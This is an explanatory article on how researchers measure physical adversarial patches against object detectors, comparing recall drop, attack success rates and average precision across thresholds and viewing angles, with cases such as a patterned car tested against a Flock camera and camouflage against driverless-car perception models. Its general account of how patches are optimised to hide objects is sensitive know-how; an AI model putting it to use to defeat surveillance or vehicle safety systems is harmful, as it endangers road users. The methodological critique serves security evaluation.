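# Measuring physical adversarial patches against object detectors: clean and patched recall across viewing angles

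## Adversarial patches, object detectors and recall

A physical adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make an object detector fail on the object that carries it. An object detector is software that finds objects such as cars, people and road signs in an image and marks where each one is. Driverless cars and many surveillance cameras depend on detectors. To test whether a patch works, researchers photograph an object with and without it, run the detector on both sets of images, and compare the share of objects detected at each viewing angle.

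Public claims about patches often rest on much less evidence. In August 2026 the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen and the YouTube outlet Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The camera came from Flock, whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse* (2026) quoted Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* (2026) reported that the camera had recorded the car without classifying it as one, but called this "still a single test". Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, was less guarded and wrote that such patterns can "successfully prevent surveillance cameras from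 detecting vehicles".

A later Carscoops article on Donut Media's testing gave a more mixed account. The camera's software reported a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence when the car had no wrap. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered more of the car.

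Swearingen's statement and the later article are compatible, because one failure is enough for a demonstration. Measuring the effect requires a failure rate, so someone has to report how many times the car passed, where the camera stood, and how often the same camera missed the same car without the pattern. The extra wrap in the last step of the Yaris test both added pattern and hid more of the car, and only a plain covering of the same size could separate the two effects.

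Swearingen also told reporters about some 31 million earlier tests, which were part of developing the pattern. According to TechSpot, the system runs each pattern against detection software and adjusts the pattern whenever the software still identifies the object. Because this kind of search keeps whatever happened to succeed, its own trials tend to overstate how well the pattern works, so the finished pattern needs to be tested on images not used in the search.

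Academic work has had a similar weakness. VentureBeat's *study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance ai* (2020) quoted a review that found some papers "did not robustly test the tech in real life", or described their tests in too little detail for anyone to evaluate or repeat them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) still describes real-world assessment as limited and mostly qualitative, and attributes this largely to the labour of making and testing patches repeatably. Its protocol shows each patch on a screen and uses life-size cardboard cut-outs in place of people, which keeps pose and placement constant across patches.

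### From an image to a list of detections

An image classifier returns one label for the whole image, while an object detector returns a list of detections. Each detection has a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain how the detector YOLO v2 produces its list of detections. The network divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805 candidate boxes per image. For each box, it predicts a position and size, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes.

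Nearly all of these candidates are useless, and two further steps remove them. The first multiplies the probability that a box contains an object by the probability of its most likely class, and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold. A box with an object probability of 0.6 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.3 scores 0.18. A threshold of 0.1, which Eykholt and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps this box, but a threshold of 0.25, which they give as YOLO v2's default, discards it.

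The second step, non-max suppression, removes duplicates, because neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

Whether a patch appears to work can depend on the threshold chosen by the person running the detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, thought their face detector reported faces too easily and raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose a patch lowers a face's score from 0.9 to 0.7. The detector would still report the face with a threshold of 0.6 but would miss it with a threshold of 0.8.

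### Hits, misses and recall

To score a detector, a person first draws a box around every object of interest in the test images. These labelled boxes serve as the truth. A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with a labelled one, so the tester needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

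IoU = area of intersection / area of union

If a labelled box and a predicted box are both 100 pixels square, and the predicted box is displaced sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. With a displacement of 40 pixels, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, and the IoU falls to 0.43. Under a common rule, a detection counts only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the first box counts and the second does not. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) cites this rule for YOLO.

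A predicted box that has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with a labelled object is a true positive. A labelled object with no such box is a miss, or false negative. A predicted box that matches no labelled object is a false positive. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

Recall does not account for false positives, so a useless detector could reach perfect recall by covering the image with boxes. This is one reason researchers also use other scores, such as average precision.

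Suppose a tester takes ten photographs of parked cars, one car in each, all from the same camera position. In nine of them the detector places a well-fitting "car" box, with scores of 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.22. In the tenth its only box has an IoU of 0.43, so that car is a miss whatever the score. The tester then fixes a patch to each car and retakes the photographs. The well-fitting boxes now score 0.81, 0.66, 0.47, 0.31, 0.21, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and the tenth car is again a miss.

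| Confidence threshold | Cars detected without the patch | Cars detected with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The middle column shows clean recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds in images without the patch. The right-hand column shows patched recall, the share it finds in images with the patch. The patch looks powerful at a threshold of 0.5 and weak at 0.1, although every row uses the same patch, cars and detector.

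Clean recall in this example never reaches 10 of 10, and real detectors also fall short of perfect recall. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that even the best stop-sign detection is imperfect, so a system will get some ordinary signs wrong without an attack. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an early study of physical attacks on the detector Faster R-CNN, collects photographs of signs that people read correctly but the detector did not, including signs in another language, signs with graffiti or stickers, and signs partly hidden by the weather. A tester who counts only the misses in patched images will wrongly attribute ordinary failures like these to the patch.

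### How designers optimise a patch, and for what

Designers search for a patch by placing a trial pattern on the object in many images, running the detector, and changing the pattern's colours in whatever way lowers the detector's score for that object. After hundreds or thousands of small changes, the score may fall below the threshold.

It is hard to make one pattern work from many camera positions. Lu, Sibai and Fabry could defeat a detector on a single image with tiny changes, but a pattern that kept working as the camera moved had to alter the sign's appearance drastically. They had 22 videos from a camera approaching stop signs, and used 12 to search for the pattern, five to decide when to stop the search, and five only for testing.

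Other designers, such as Bagley and colleagues, simulate changes of view by applying random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise to the pattern during the search. They look for a pattern that does well on average across these variations. This does not guarantee that the pattern will work from views outside the simulated range, so a test should state that range and, ideally, go beyond it.

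A patch can be designed to hide an object, so that the detector returns no box for it, which Eykholt and colleagues call a disappearance attack. A patch may instead change the object's class. In some of the images that Lu, Sibai and Fabry altered digitally, Faster R-CNN labelled a stop sign as a vase or a kite. A patch may also create a false object. In the creation attack of Eykholt and colleagues, stickers led the detector to report stop signs where there were none, though they described those results as preliminary.

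Recall measures whether a patch hides objects from the detector, but it also counts mislabelled objects as misses. If the detector labels a stop sign as a kite, recall for stop signs counts a miss, just as if there were no box. The two errors may differ for a driverless car, since a mislabelled box still records that something is there. A tester interested only in hiding therefore has to note which misses came with a box of another class. Recall doesn't change when the detector reports objects that aren't there, so a tester has to count those as false positives.

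### Azimuth, elevation and distance

Azimuth, elevation and distance describe the camera's position relative to the patch. Azimuth is the horizontal angle, which is 0 degrees when the camera is straight in front of the patch and 90 degrees when the patch is edge-on to the camera. Elevation is the vertical angle, which is 0 degrees when the camera is level with the patch and increases as the camera moves above it. Distance is the straight-line distance from the camera to the patch. In testing, a view is one combination of the three.

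A flat patch changes shape and size in the image as any of these numbers changes. For a camera at the patch's own height, a good approximation is

width in pixels ≈ f × w × cos(azimuth) / distance

where w is the real width of the patch and f is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. With f = 2,000, a patch half a metre square is 200 pixels wide from 5 metres and 100 pixels wide from 10 metres. If the camera stays at 10 metres but moves round to an azimuth of 60 degrees, the width falls to about 50 pixels while the height stays near 100, so the image contains a squashed version of the pattern with half its horizontal detail gone. Elevation squashes the pattern vertically in the same way.

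The loss of detail matters because a patch often depends on fine colour patterns. When the patch covers fewer pixels, each pixel blends a larger area of it. Bagley and colleagues explain that this blending smooths away the fine patterns and weakens the attack. The patch's position in the frame can also matter, because a detector such as YOLO v2 uses different grid cells to detect an object as it moves across the image.

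The object also looks smaller from farther away, which makes it harder to detect. In the videos that Lu, Sibai and colleagues examined, YOLO and Faster R-CNN were both less accurate on small stop signs, and YOLO failed at larger sign sizes than Faster R-CNN did. When patched recall is low from far away, distance alone may therefore account for much of the loss.

### The dispute over stop signs

An early argument about whether physical attacks on detectors were possible centred on viewing angle and distance. In 2017 Ivan Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs with full printed posters or stickers so that a road-sign classifier misread them from a range of angles and distances. In October of that year Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos of these signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

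They attributed this to the difference between a classifier and a detector. Evtimov's group had cropped each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are seldom exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage at varying positions and sizes. A successful pattern would have to work despite this variation across what they called "two angles and a scale", in effect azimuth, elevation and distance. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

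They offered frames and videos as evidence, without counts, and wrote that the effects were so strong that "there is no point in significance testing". That is a fair judgement for the signs they examined, because the detectors plainly worked. But they gave no detection rate to compare later patches against.

The gap they had pointed to closed quickly. In December 2017 three of the four authors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, with patterns aimed at Faster R-CNN itself. On a real sign, the two milder patterns fooled the detector only occasionally, and the most extreme one did so more often. Their attempts with small stickers mostly failed. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original signs, reported that YOLO v2 failed to detect their poster in 85.6 percent of indoor video frames and 72.5 percent of outdoor ones. The figures for stickers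 were 85 and 63.5 percent. Faster R-CNN, for which they had not optimised the poster, failed to detect it in 85.9 percent of indoor frames but only 40.2 percent of outdoor ones.

By then the open question was how often such patterns worked and from where. Answering it requires failure rates for both patterned and ordinary signs under matching conditions. The December 2017 paper gives both for many of its tests, broken down by distance. The table shows Faster R-CNN's detections in two of these tests. One used a dark sign with the most extreme pattern, set against trees, and the other used a bright sign with a milder pattern, set against the sky.

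| | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, ordinary sign | 17 of 17 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |
| Trees, patterned sign | 0 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 11 |
| Sky, ordinary sign | 0 of 26 | 1 of 11 | 14 of 21 |
| Sky, patterned sign | 5 of 26 | 10 of 11 | 21 of 21 |

Against the trees, the pattern appears to have had a large effect that shrank as the camera came closer. Recall for the patterned sign rose from zero to 29 percent and then 73 percent, while the detector found the ordinary sign every time. In the sky rows, the detector missed the patterned sign in 21 of 26 distant frames, but it missed the ordinary sign in all 26, so those misses are not evidence that the pattern hid the sign. The patterned sign was also 30 inches across and the ordinary one 20, so at any given distance the ordinary sign filled less than half the area in the image. That difference may explain why the detector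 found the patterned sign more often against the sky, and it means that neither row isolates the pattern's effect.

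## Recall drop, attack success rate and average precision

Researchers report the effect of a patch as a recall drop, an attack success rate or a fall in average precision, and the same photographs can give a different figure for each. Much of the difference comes from which misses the tester counts and what the tester divides them by. Both choices are easiest to follow in a table of matched pairs.

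### Counting matched pairs

A matched pair is a clean image and a patched image of the same object, taken under the same conditions apart from the patch. After running the detector on both images, the tester puts each pair in one of four cells:

| | Detected with the patch | Missed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without the patch | a | b |
| Missed without the patch | c | d |

The total number of pairs is n = a + b + c + d. An image with several labelled objects contributes one pair for each object.

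Suppose a tester photographs 40 parked cars from one view, first without a patch and then with one. The detector finds 18 cars in both images (a), 14 only without the patch (b), 2 only with it (c) and 6 in neither (d). These four counts give every measure in the next table.

| Measure | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | (a + b) / n | 32/40 = 80% | How often the detector finds a car without the patch |
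| Patched recall | (a + c) / n | 20/40 = 50% | How often it finds a car with the patch |
| Recall drop | (b − c) / n | 12/40 = 30 percentage points | How much detection the patch costs at this view |
| Relative drop | (b − c) / (a + b) | 12/32 = 37.5% | How large that cost is as a share of clean recall |
| Conditional attack success rate | b / (a + b) | 14/32 = 43.75% | How often the detector misses a patched car that it found when clean |
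| Raw miss rate | (b + d) / n | 20/40 = 50% | How often it misses a patched car, for any reason |

The recall drop is clean recall minus patched recall, or (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n. This simplifies to (b − c)/n, so only the pairs whose result changed affect it. Significance tests for matched pairs also use b and c.

A paper could report either 43.75 percent or 50 percent as its "attack success rate", because researchers use the term for both measures. The 85.6 percent that Eykholt and colleagues reported for their stop-sign poster was a raw miss rate, the share of all video frames in which the detector failed to find the sign. A raw miss rate is useful to a driver who wants to avoid a camera for whatever reason it fails. But it overstates the patch's effect, because in this example it includes six cars that the detector missed even without the patch. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on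 road signs, avoids some of this ambiguity by defining success over matching lists of signs with and without a patch and reporting the raw miss rate as well.

*DAP* (2023) instead uses video of people wearing patches on T-shirts and considers only the frames in which the detector missed the person. Its own patch was visible in 92.01 percent of those frames, and a rival patch in 57.22 percent of the corresponding ones. The paper interprets these figures as the share of misses that each patch caused. But they also depend on how long each patch was in view. A patch that had no effect but appeared in 92 percent of all frames would also appear in about 92 percent of the missed ones.

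### Recall drop or conditional success rate

The detector found the two cars in cell c only with the patch on. This can happen when a car's score lies close to the threshold, because a small change in light or camera position can move the score across it in either direction. Covering part of an object can also make it easier to detect. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven models that draw boxes around people. One of them, InternVL3-2B, found the person in about 276 of 999 clean street images (27.6 percent), and in 305 when the person had a plain grey square on them. So at least 29 or so of those images must belong in cell c.

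The recall drop subtracts such cases, while the conditional success rate ignores them. In the parked-car example, this explains why the relative drop is 37.5 percent and the conditional success rate is 43.75 percent, a difference of 2/32, or 6.25 percentage points.

Ignoring c can make a useless patch look effective. Suppose a patch has no effect, and the detector finds a car in 80 percent of photographs from some view, with hits and misses falling at random. Out of 100 pairs, about 64 will show a detection in both images, 16 only in the clean image, 16 only in the patched image and 4 in neither. The recall drop is zero, but the conditional success rate is 16/80, or 20 percent. At a more distant view with a clean recall of 40 percent, the same patch would have a conditional success rate of 60 percent. Real misses are less random, because a detector tends to miss the same difficult cars, but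 some misses that the patch did not cause will still end up in cell b.

The recall drop has a different weakness in that it can never exceed clean recall. If the detector finds 40 percent of unpatched cars and the patch hides every one of those, the recall drop is only 40 points, while the conditional success rate is 100 percent. Liang and colleagues make a similar argument against subtraction and prefer a conditional rate. They calculate theirs on images in which the model still finds the person under a grey square the size of the patch, whereas most researchers use clean images. This can leave few images. For example, InternVL3-2B's rate on the street images is based on 305 of the 999.

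The two measures also need different data. The recall drop depends only on two totals, 32 and 20 in the example, so a tester can calculate it from separate collections of clean and patched images. A conditional success rate needs paired clean and patched images, because with the same two totals b could be anything from 12 to 20, and the rate anything from 37.5 to 62.5 percent.

Recall drop is the safer main measure for comparing viewing angles because an inert patch scores zero at every angle. Testers should report it beside clean recall so that readers can see how much recall the patch could have removed. If testers also publish a, b, c and d for each view, readers can calculate the other measures themselves.

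### Average precision

Many digital tests use neither measure and report average precision (AP), a score that summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

To calculate AP, the tester ranks all the boxes from every test image by confidence and goes down the list. Each new box changes the running precision, and each correct box also raises recall. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall:

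AP = sum over the list of (rise in recall at each box × precision at that box)

Suppose the test images contain four people. Without patches, the detector draws four correct boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and nothing else. Precision is 100 percent at every level of recall, so AP is 100 percent. With patches, suppose the detector draws the same four boxes with the same scores, but also mistakes two of the patches for small people.

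| Score | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | on a patch | 0/1 | 0/4 |
| 0.95 | on a person | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.93 | on a patch | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | on a person | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | on a person | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.60 | on a person | 4/6 | 4/4 |

Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, so AP is ¼ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/6), or 57 percent. (Some benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve first, which would give 67 percent here.) AP has fallen by 43 points even though the detector still finds all four people with unchanged confidence.

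Researchers treat these extra boxes differently. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) removes false positives that overlap the patch before calculating AP, so mistaking the patch for an object doesn't lower the score. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) puts patches on people during evaluation, but sometimes also pastes the same patch at a random place in the image. If the detector sees a person in one of these stray patches, AP falls, so the score reflects both missed people and false detections.

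AP can also stay the same when a patch has a large effect. Suppose a patch lowers every person's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and causes no false positives. The ranked list still contains only correct boxes, so AP stays at 100 percent as long as the tester includes boxes with scores that low, but a camera with a threshold of 0.5 would miss everyone.

AP also depends on the overlap rule. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a common convention with ten steps. If every box has an IoU of 0.92 with its person, the boxes count at nine of the ten steps. If a patch lowers every IoU to 0.72, they count at only five. If there are no other false positives, the averaged AP falls from 90 to 50 percent, although every person still counts as detected at the usual threshold of 0.5.

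When a test covers several classes of object, researchers average the AP of each class to get mean average precision, or mAP. In a test on people alone, mAP equals AP. Researchers still commonly report results in mAP. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) compares patches by mAP across seven detectors and two image collections. AP was designed to summarize a detector's overall quality and does so reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for recall when the question is whether a patch hides an object.

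### Labels taken from the detector's own predictions

Recall and AP both need labels that show where the objects really are. Because drawing these by hand takes time, many patch researchers run the detector on the clean images and use its boxes as the labels. Bagley and colleagues state that they do this in their digital tests. As a result, their table lists a clean AP of 100 percent for all eight detectors, from the old YOLOv2 to the transformer-based DETR.

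Many papers use a detector's predictions on clean images as ground truth. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) takes each detector's boxes on the original images as true labels, which sets clean mAP at 100 percent. *DePatch* (2024) uses clean predictions with confidence above 0.5, and *Diffusion to Confusion* uses the detectors' clean predictions as reference labels when testing patches on a second image collection. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues describe clean predictions as the accepted ground truth for attacks on detectors.

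Such labels omit any object that the detector missed in the clean image. In the parked-car example, they omit the eight cars in cells c and d, so n falls from 40 to 32 and clean recall becomes 32/32. The recall drop, the relative drop, the conditional success rate and the raw miss rate all become 14/32, or 43.75 percent. The two cars that the detector found only with the patch have no label, so their boxes count as false positives and can lower AP.

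The choice of labels matters most when a tester compares views. Suppose the detector finds all 40 clean cars from nearby, and the patch hides 20 of them. From far away, the detector finds only 8 of the 40 clean cars, and the patch hides 4. With labels from clean predictions, the patch removes half of the detections in both cases and appears equally strong. With hand-drawn labels, the recall drop is 50 points nearby and 10 points far away, and the clean recall of 20% far away shows that the detector missed most cars there even without the patch.

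The detector's mistakes on clean images also become part of the ground truth. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method* places its patches using the coordinates of the detected boxes. If the detector had mistaken a lamp post for a person, the post would receive a patch, and the loss of that false detection would count as a success for the patch.

These labels are defensible when the only question is how often a patch defeats a detector that was working. The result is then a conditional measure and should be called one. A clean AP of 100 percent follows from the labelling and does not measure how well the detector performs.

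### Confidence thresholds

A patch can weaken a detection without removing it. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the pair stays in cell a at a threshold of 0.5 but moves to cell b at 0.7.

Some researchers therefore report the scores themselves. In their physical tests, Bagley and colleagues take the highest detection score in each frame and average it over the frames for each patch. This average can show that a patch weakens detection even when it has not yet caused a miss, but it does not determine how many objects the detector finds. Ten frames at 0.6 average 0.6, and so does a set of five frames at 0.95 and five at 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 100 percent for the first set and 50 percent for the second.

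The threshold can change which detector looks more robust. Liang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each model and pasted it digitally onto people in 331 test images. The table shows the conditional success rate, in percent, for three detectors that look for any object the user names in words.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
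| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

GDINO-Tiny resists its patch better than YOLO-World does at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.4 it fails more than three times as often. The paper's main results use 0.3, a conventional setting for this kind of detector, but that row alone does not show how quickly the figures change at lower and higher thresholds.

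Another approach is to build a threshold into the definition of success. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) takes the class with the highest score in the clean image and counts a digital attack as successful only if that score falls by at least 0.25 and ends no higher than 0.10. This rule is demanding for objects detected with high confidence, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.15 does not count even though most detectors would discard the box. A fall from 0.30 to 0.08 does not count either, because the change is only 0.22, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would have lost the object.

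No single threshold suits every detector and use, so it is best to report clean and patched recall at several stated thresholds, including the one the real system uses. For the ten parked cars in the earlier example, the recall drop was 50 points at a threshold of 0.5, 40 at 0.25 and 20 at 0.1. With enough images, a tester can plot both recalls against the threshold, and the vertical gap between the curves is the recall drop at each threshold. Unlike AP, these curves leave out false positives, which need a separate count.

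### Wrong boxes and wrong classes

A miss in cell b can mean that the detector returned nothing, drew a box in the wrong place, or gave the object the wrong label. Most definitions of attack success combine these cases. *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks detectors for aerial and satellite images, counts an object as gone if no valid prediction of the same class remains, even if a box with another label remains.

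Suppose that, of the 14 cars in cell b, 9 have no box, 3 have a well-placed box labelled "truck", and 2 have a "car" box that overlaps the car too little. All 14 count towards the conditional success rate of 43.75 percent, but only 9 of the 32 cars, or 28 percent, have no box.

Cao and colleagues argue that combining these outcomes exaggerates the danger of patches to pedestrians. In some of their examples, a patch splits one good box into several smaller ones or shrinks it to cover only the upper body. Under the usual rule, the person counts as missed and each stray box as a false positive, so recall and precision both fall. A driverless car would probably still brake, because the detector has found somebody in its path.

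They propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the labelled box, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The table compares three patterns on the Faster R-CNN detector, with results averaged over eight image collections. AdvTshirt and T-SEA are earlier patches optimised against a different detector, YOLO v2.

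| Pattern | mAP (lower means a stronger patch) | Ordinary success rate | Practical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.50% | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86% | 36.50% | 44.91% |
| T-SEA | 53.39% | 32.41% | 26.03% |

T-SEA is the strongest patch by mAP, but by the practical success rate it barely beats a random pattern and falls well behind AdvTshirt. This fits the explanation that T-SEA often degrades bounding boxes without removing them.

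The two success rates in the table are not directly comparable because the ordinary rate counts people and the practical rate counts images, and an image with five people offers five chances of a success. The practical rate can also overlook missed pedestrians in crowds. If the detector misses one pedestrian but finds the person beside them, and that person's box touches the missed pedestrian, both count as detected. The practical rate is suited to judging whether a car would brake, but hand-checked categories of failure would show more about what the patch did.

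Liang and colleagues divide failures into omission, where the model returns no box, substitution, where the box lands on the patch, and displacement, where the box fits neither the patch nor the person closely enough. On images similar to those used to optimise the patch, the conditional attack success rate against GDINO-Tiny was 63.6 percent, with omissions accounting for 49.4 percentage points. On street images from Waymo's driverless cars, the rate was 62.1 percent, but omissions accounted for only 8.8 points. In most of the Waymo failures, the model still returned a box, sometimes one partly on the person, since displacement includes boxes that fall just short of the required overlap.

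For a model that always draws a box, the measured failure rate can depend mostly on the overlap required. Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes box coordinates as text, failed on 20.1 percent of images at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and on 95.6 percent at a threshold of 0.9. Even when it failed, it still returned a box, so someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that the patch hid people from the model.

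Loose definitions are especially risky in small physical tests. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch, attached it to bottles and reported results from four photographs. The detector's top prediction was a chair in one and a television monitor in another. In the other two it was still a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but the box was in the wrong place. The paper lists all four as detector failures, but the last two would not meet its own rule for success in digital tests, which requires the bottle's score to end at 0.10 or less. For the first two, the top prediction alone doesn't show whether the detector also reported a bottle with a lower score.

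Patches that create false objects need a separate measure. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, reports the share of patches that produced at least one false detection. A detection counts only if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10 and its box is no more than twice the patch's size, because larger boxes more likely belong to something else in the scene.

### A full-size camouflaged car

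A physical study from October 2026 shows how much the choice of measure affects what readers can learn. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern to cover a whole car and attack the kind of model many driverless cars use. These models combine images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings as seen from above, then place three-dimensional boxes on the vehicles.

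They printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi, and photographed the car with six cameras arranged on a platform as they would be on a test vehicle. They collected three sets of 150 samples at various azimuths and distances: one with normal paint, one with an earlier camouflage, CNCA, and one with their own, BEVCA. Their attack success rate is the percentage of target vehicles detected with normal paint that the model misses with camouflage, or b/(a + b) in the two-by-two table. Detection requires an IoU of at least 0.5 in both cases.

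| Model | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.00% | 49.60% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.49% | 46.99% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.80% | 64.41% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 34.99% | 42.13% |

Lyu and colleagues optimised the BEVCA pattern against BEVFormer-base. On the other three models, whose internal workings they did not use, its average success rate was 51.18 percent. The definition of success is sound because it excludes cars that the model missed even with normal paint. The comparison with CNCA is also useful because BEVCA did better on all four models with the same car and cameras.

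However, the paper does not give clean recall for the physical test, so the size of the recall drop is unknown. A success rate of 49.60 percent means a drop of at most 40 points if the model found the normally painted car in 80 percent of cases, or at most 25 points if it found the car in half of them. The drop would be smaller than these limits if the model sometimes found the car only with the camouflage on. The physical results also combine all azimuths and distances, so they don't show whether the pattern works from every side or mainly from a few.

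The paper also does not state how many detected vehicles each percentage is based on. Counting one car in each of the 150 samples could not produce the reported 34.99 percent, because no fraction with a denominator of 150 or less rounds to that figure. The researchers may have counted each camera's image separately or averaged several rates, and these methods would weight the views differently.

The digital part of the study uses AP, which for BEVFormer-base fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with BEVCA. That is a relative fall of 69 percent, compared with a physical success rate of 49.60 percent. The gap between these two figures could come partly or wholly from the measures, rather than from the move from simulation to reality. The digital score includes false positives and matches boxes by the distance between their centres, while the physical rate ignores false positives and matches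 boxes by overlap.

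## Clean recall at the same view or at a reference view

When a test uses several camera positions, the measured drop in recall depends on which clean recall is the baseline. For a same-view baseline, the tester photographs the unpatched object from every position and compares each patched recall with the clean recall from that position. For a reference-view baseline, the tester measures clean recall at only one position, often straight in front of the object, and compares every patched recall with that figure. The reference-view method needs fewer photographs, but any change in recall caused by the camera's position then counts as an effect of the patch.

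### Why each view needs its own clean images

Detectors miss unpatched objects more often from some views than from others. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a wearable system that recognises construction sites for people who are blind or have low vision. Volunteers filmed seven sites in New York City from six angles and five distances, and the researchers took one clear frame from each position. The table shows how many of the seven sites the system recognised.

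| Distance | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 m | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 m | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 m | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 m | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

At 2 and 4 metres the angle made no difference. At 10 metres the system recognised six of the seven sites from the front and only three from 75 degrees. If a tester had photographed each site from 75 degrees at 10 metres with a sticker that had no effect, and compared the result with clean frames from the front, the sticker would have appeared to cut recognition by 43 percentage points. Each cell of the table covers only seven frames, so one site moves a result by 14 points. The evidence for a fall with distance is stronger, because recognition over all six angles declined from 42 of 42 frames at 2 metres to 27 of 42 at 10.

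The effect of a view also depends on the object and the setting. The system recognised sites marked by traffic cones, barrels or temporary walls from every position, but it had trouble with barricades from far away or at an angle. In underwater images, *Why Domain Matters* (2026) found that scores were about 6 points higher on average for front views than for top-down views. In drone images, however, *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) found that detectors did better with the camera pointing straight down than with a 30-degree tilt. A tester therefore cannot assume that the front view is the easiest, or reuse a clean recall figure from a study of other objects.

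A patch is responsible only for the misses it adds, but a raw miss rate also counts objects the detector would have missed without it. To find the added misses, the tester has to estimate how the detector would have performed from the same view without the patch, and clean recall at that view is the natural estimate.

If clean recall varies with the view and only the misses added by the patch count, each view needs its own clean images. Yuan and Zhang (2026) follow this reasoning in *AdvScene* when they subtract the clean failure rate from the patched failure rate in each view bin (a range of views whose images they count together). If clean recall is the same at every view, as it was for the construction sites at 2 metres, any view can supply the baseline. But the tester can only find this out by taking clean images at the other views, and those images already provide same-view baselines.

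Matching the camera position is also not enough if the objects differ. An earlier preliminary study with the same main title, *Why Domain Matters* (2026), found lower recall in top-down underwater images than in front views. Much of the gap came from scallops, which the detector often missed. The top-down images contained only 32 scallops, too few for a stable score, and recall for the other animals was about the same or slightly higher in the top-down view. A patch test can go wrong in the same way if the clean images at some view show mostly large cars and the patched images mostly small ones. The stop-sign tests of December 2017 had this problem because the patterned sign was 50% wider than the ordinary one.

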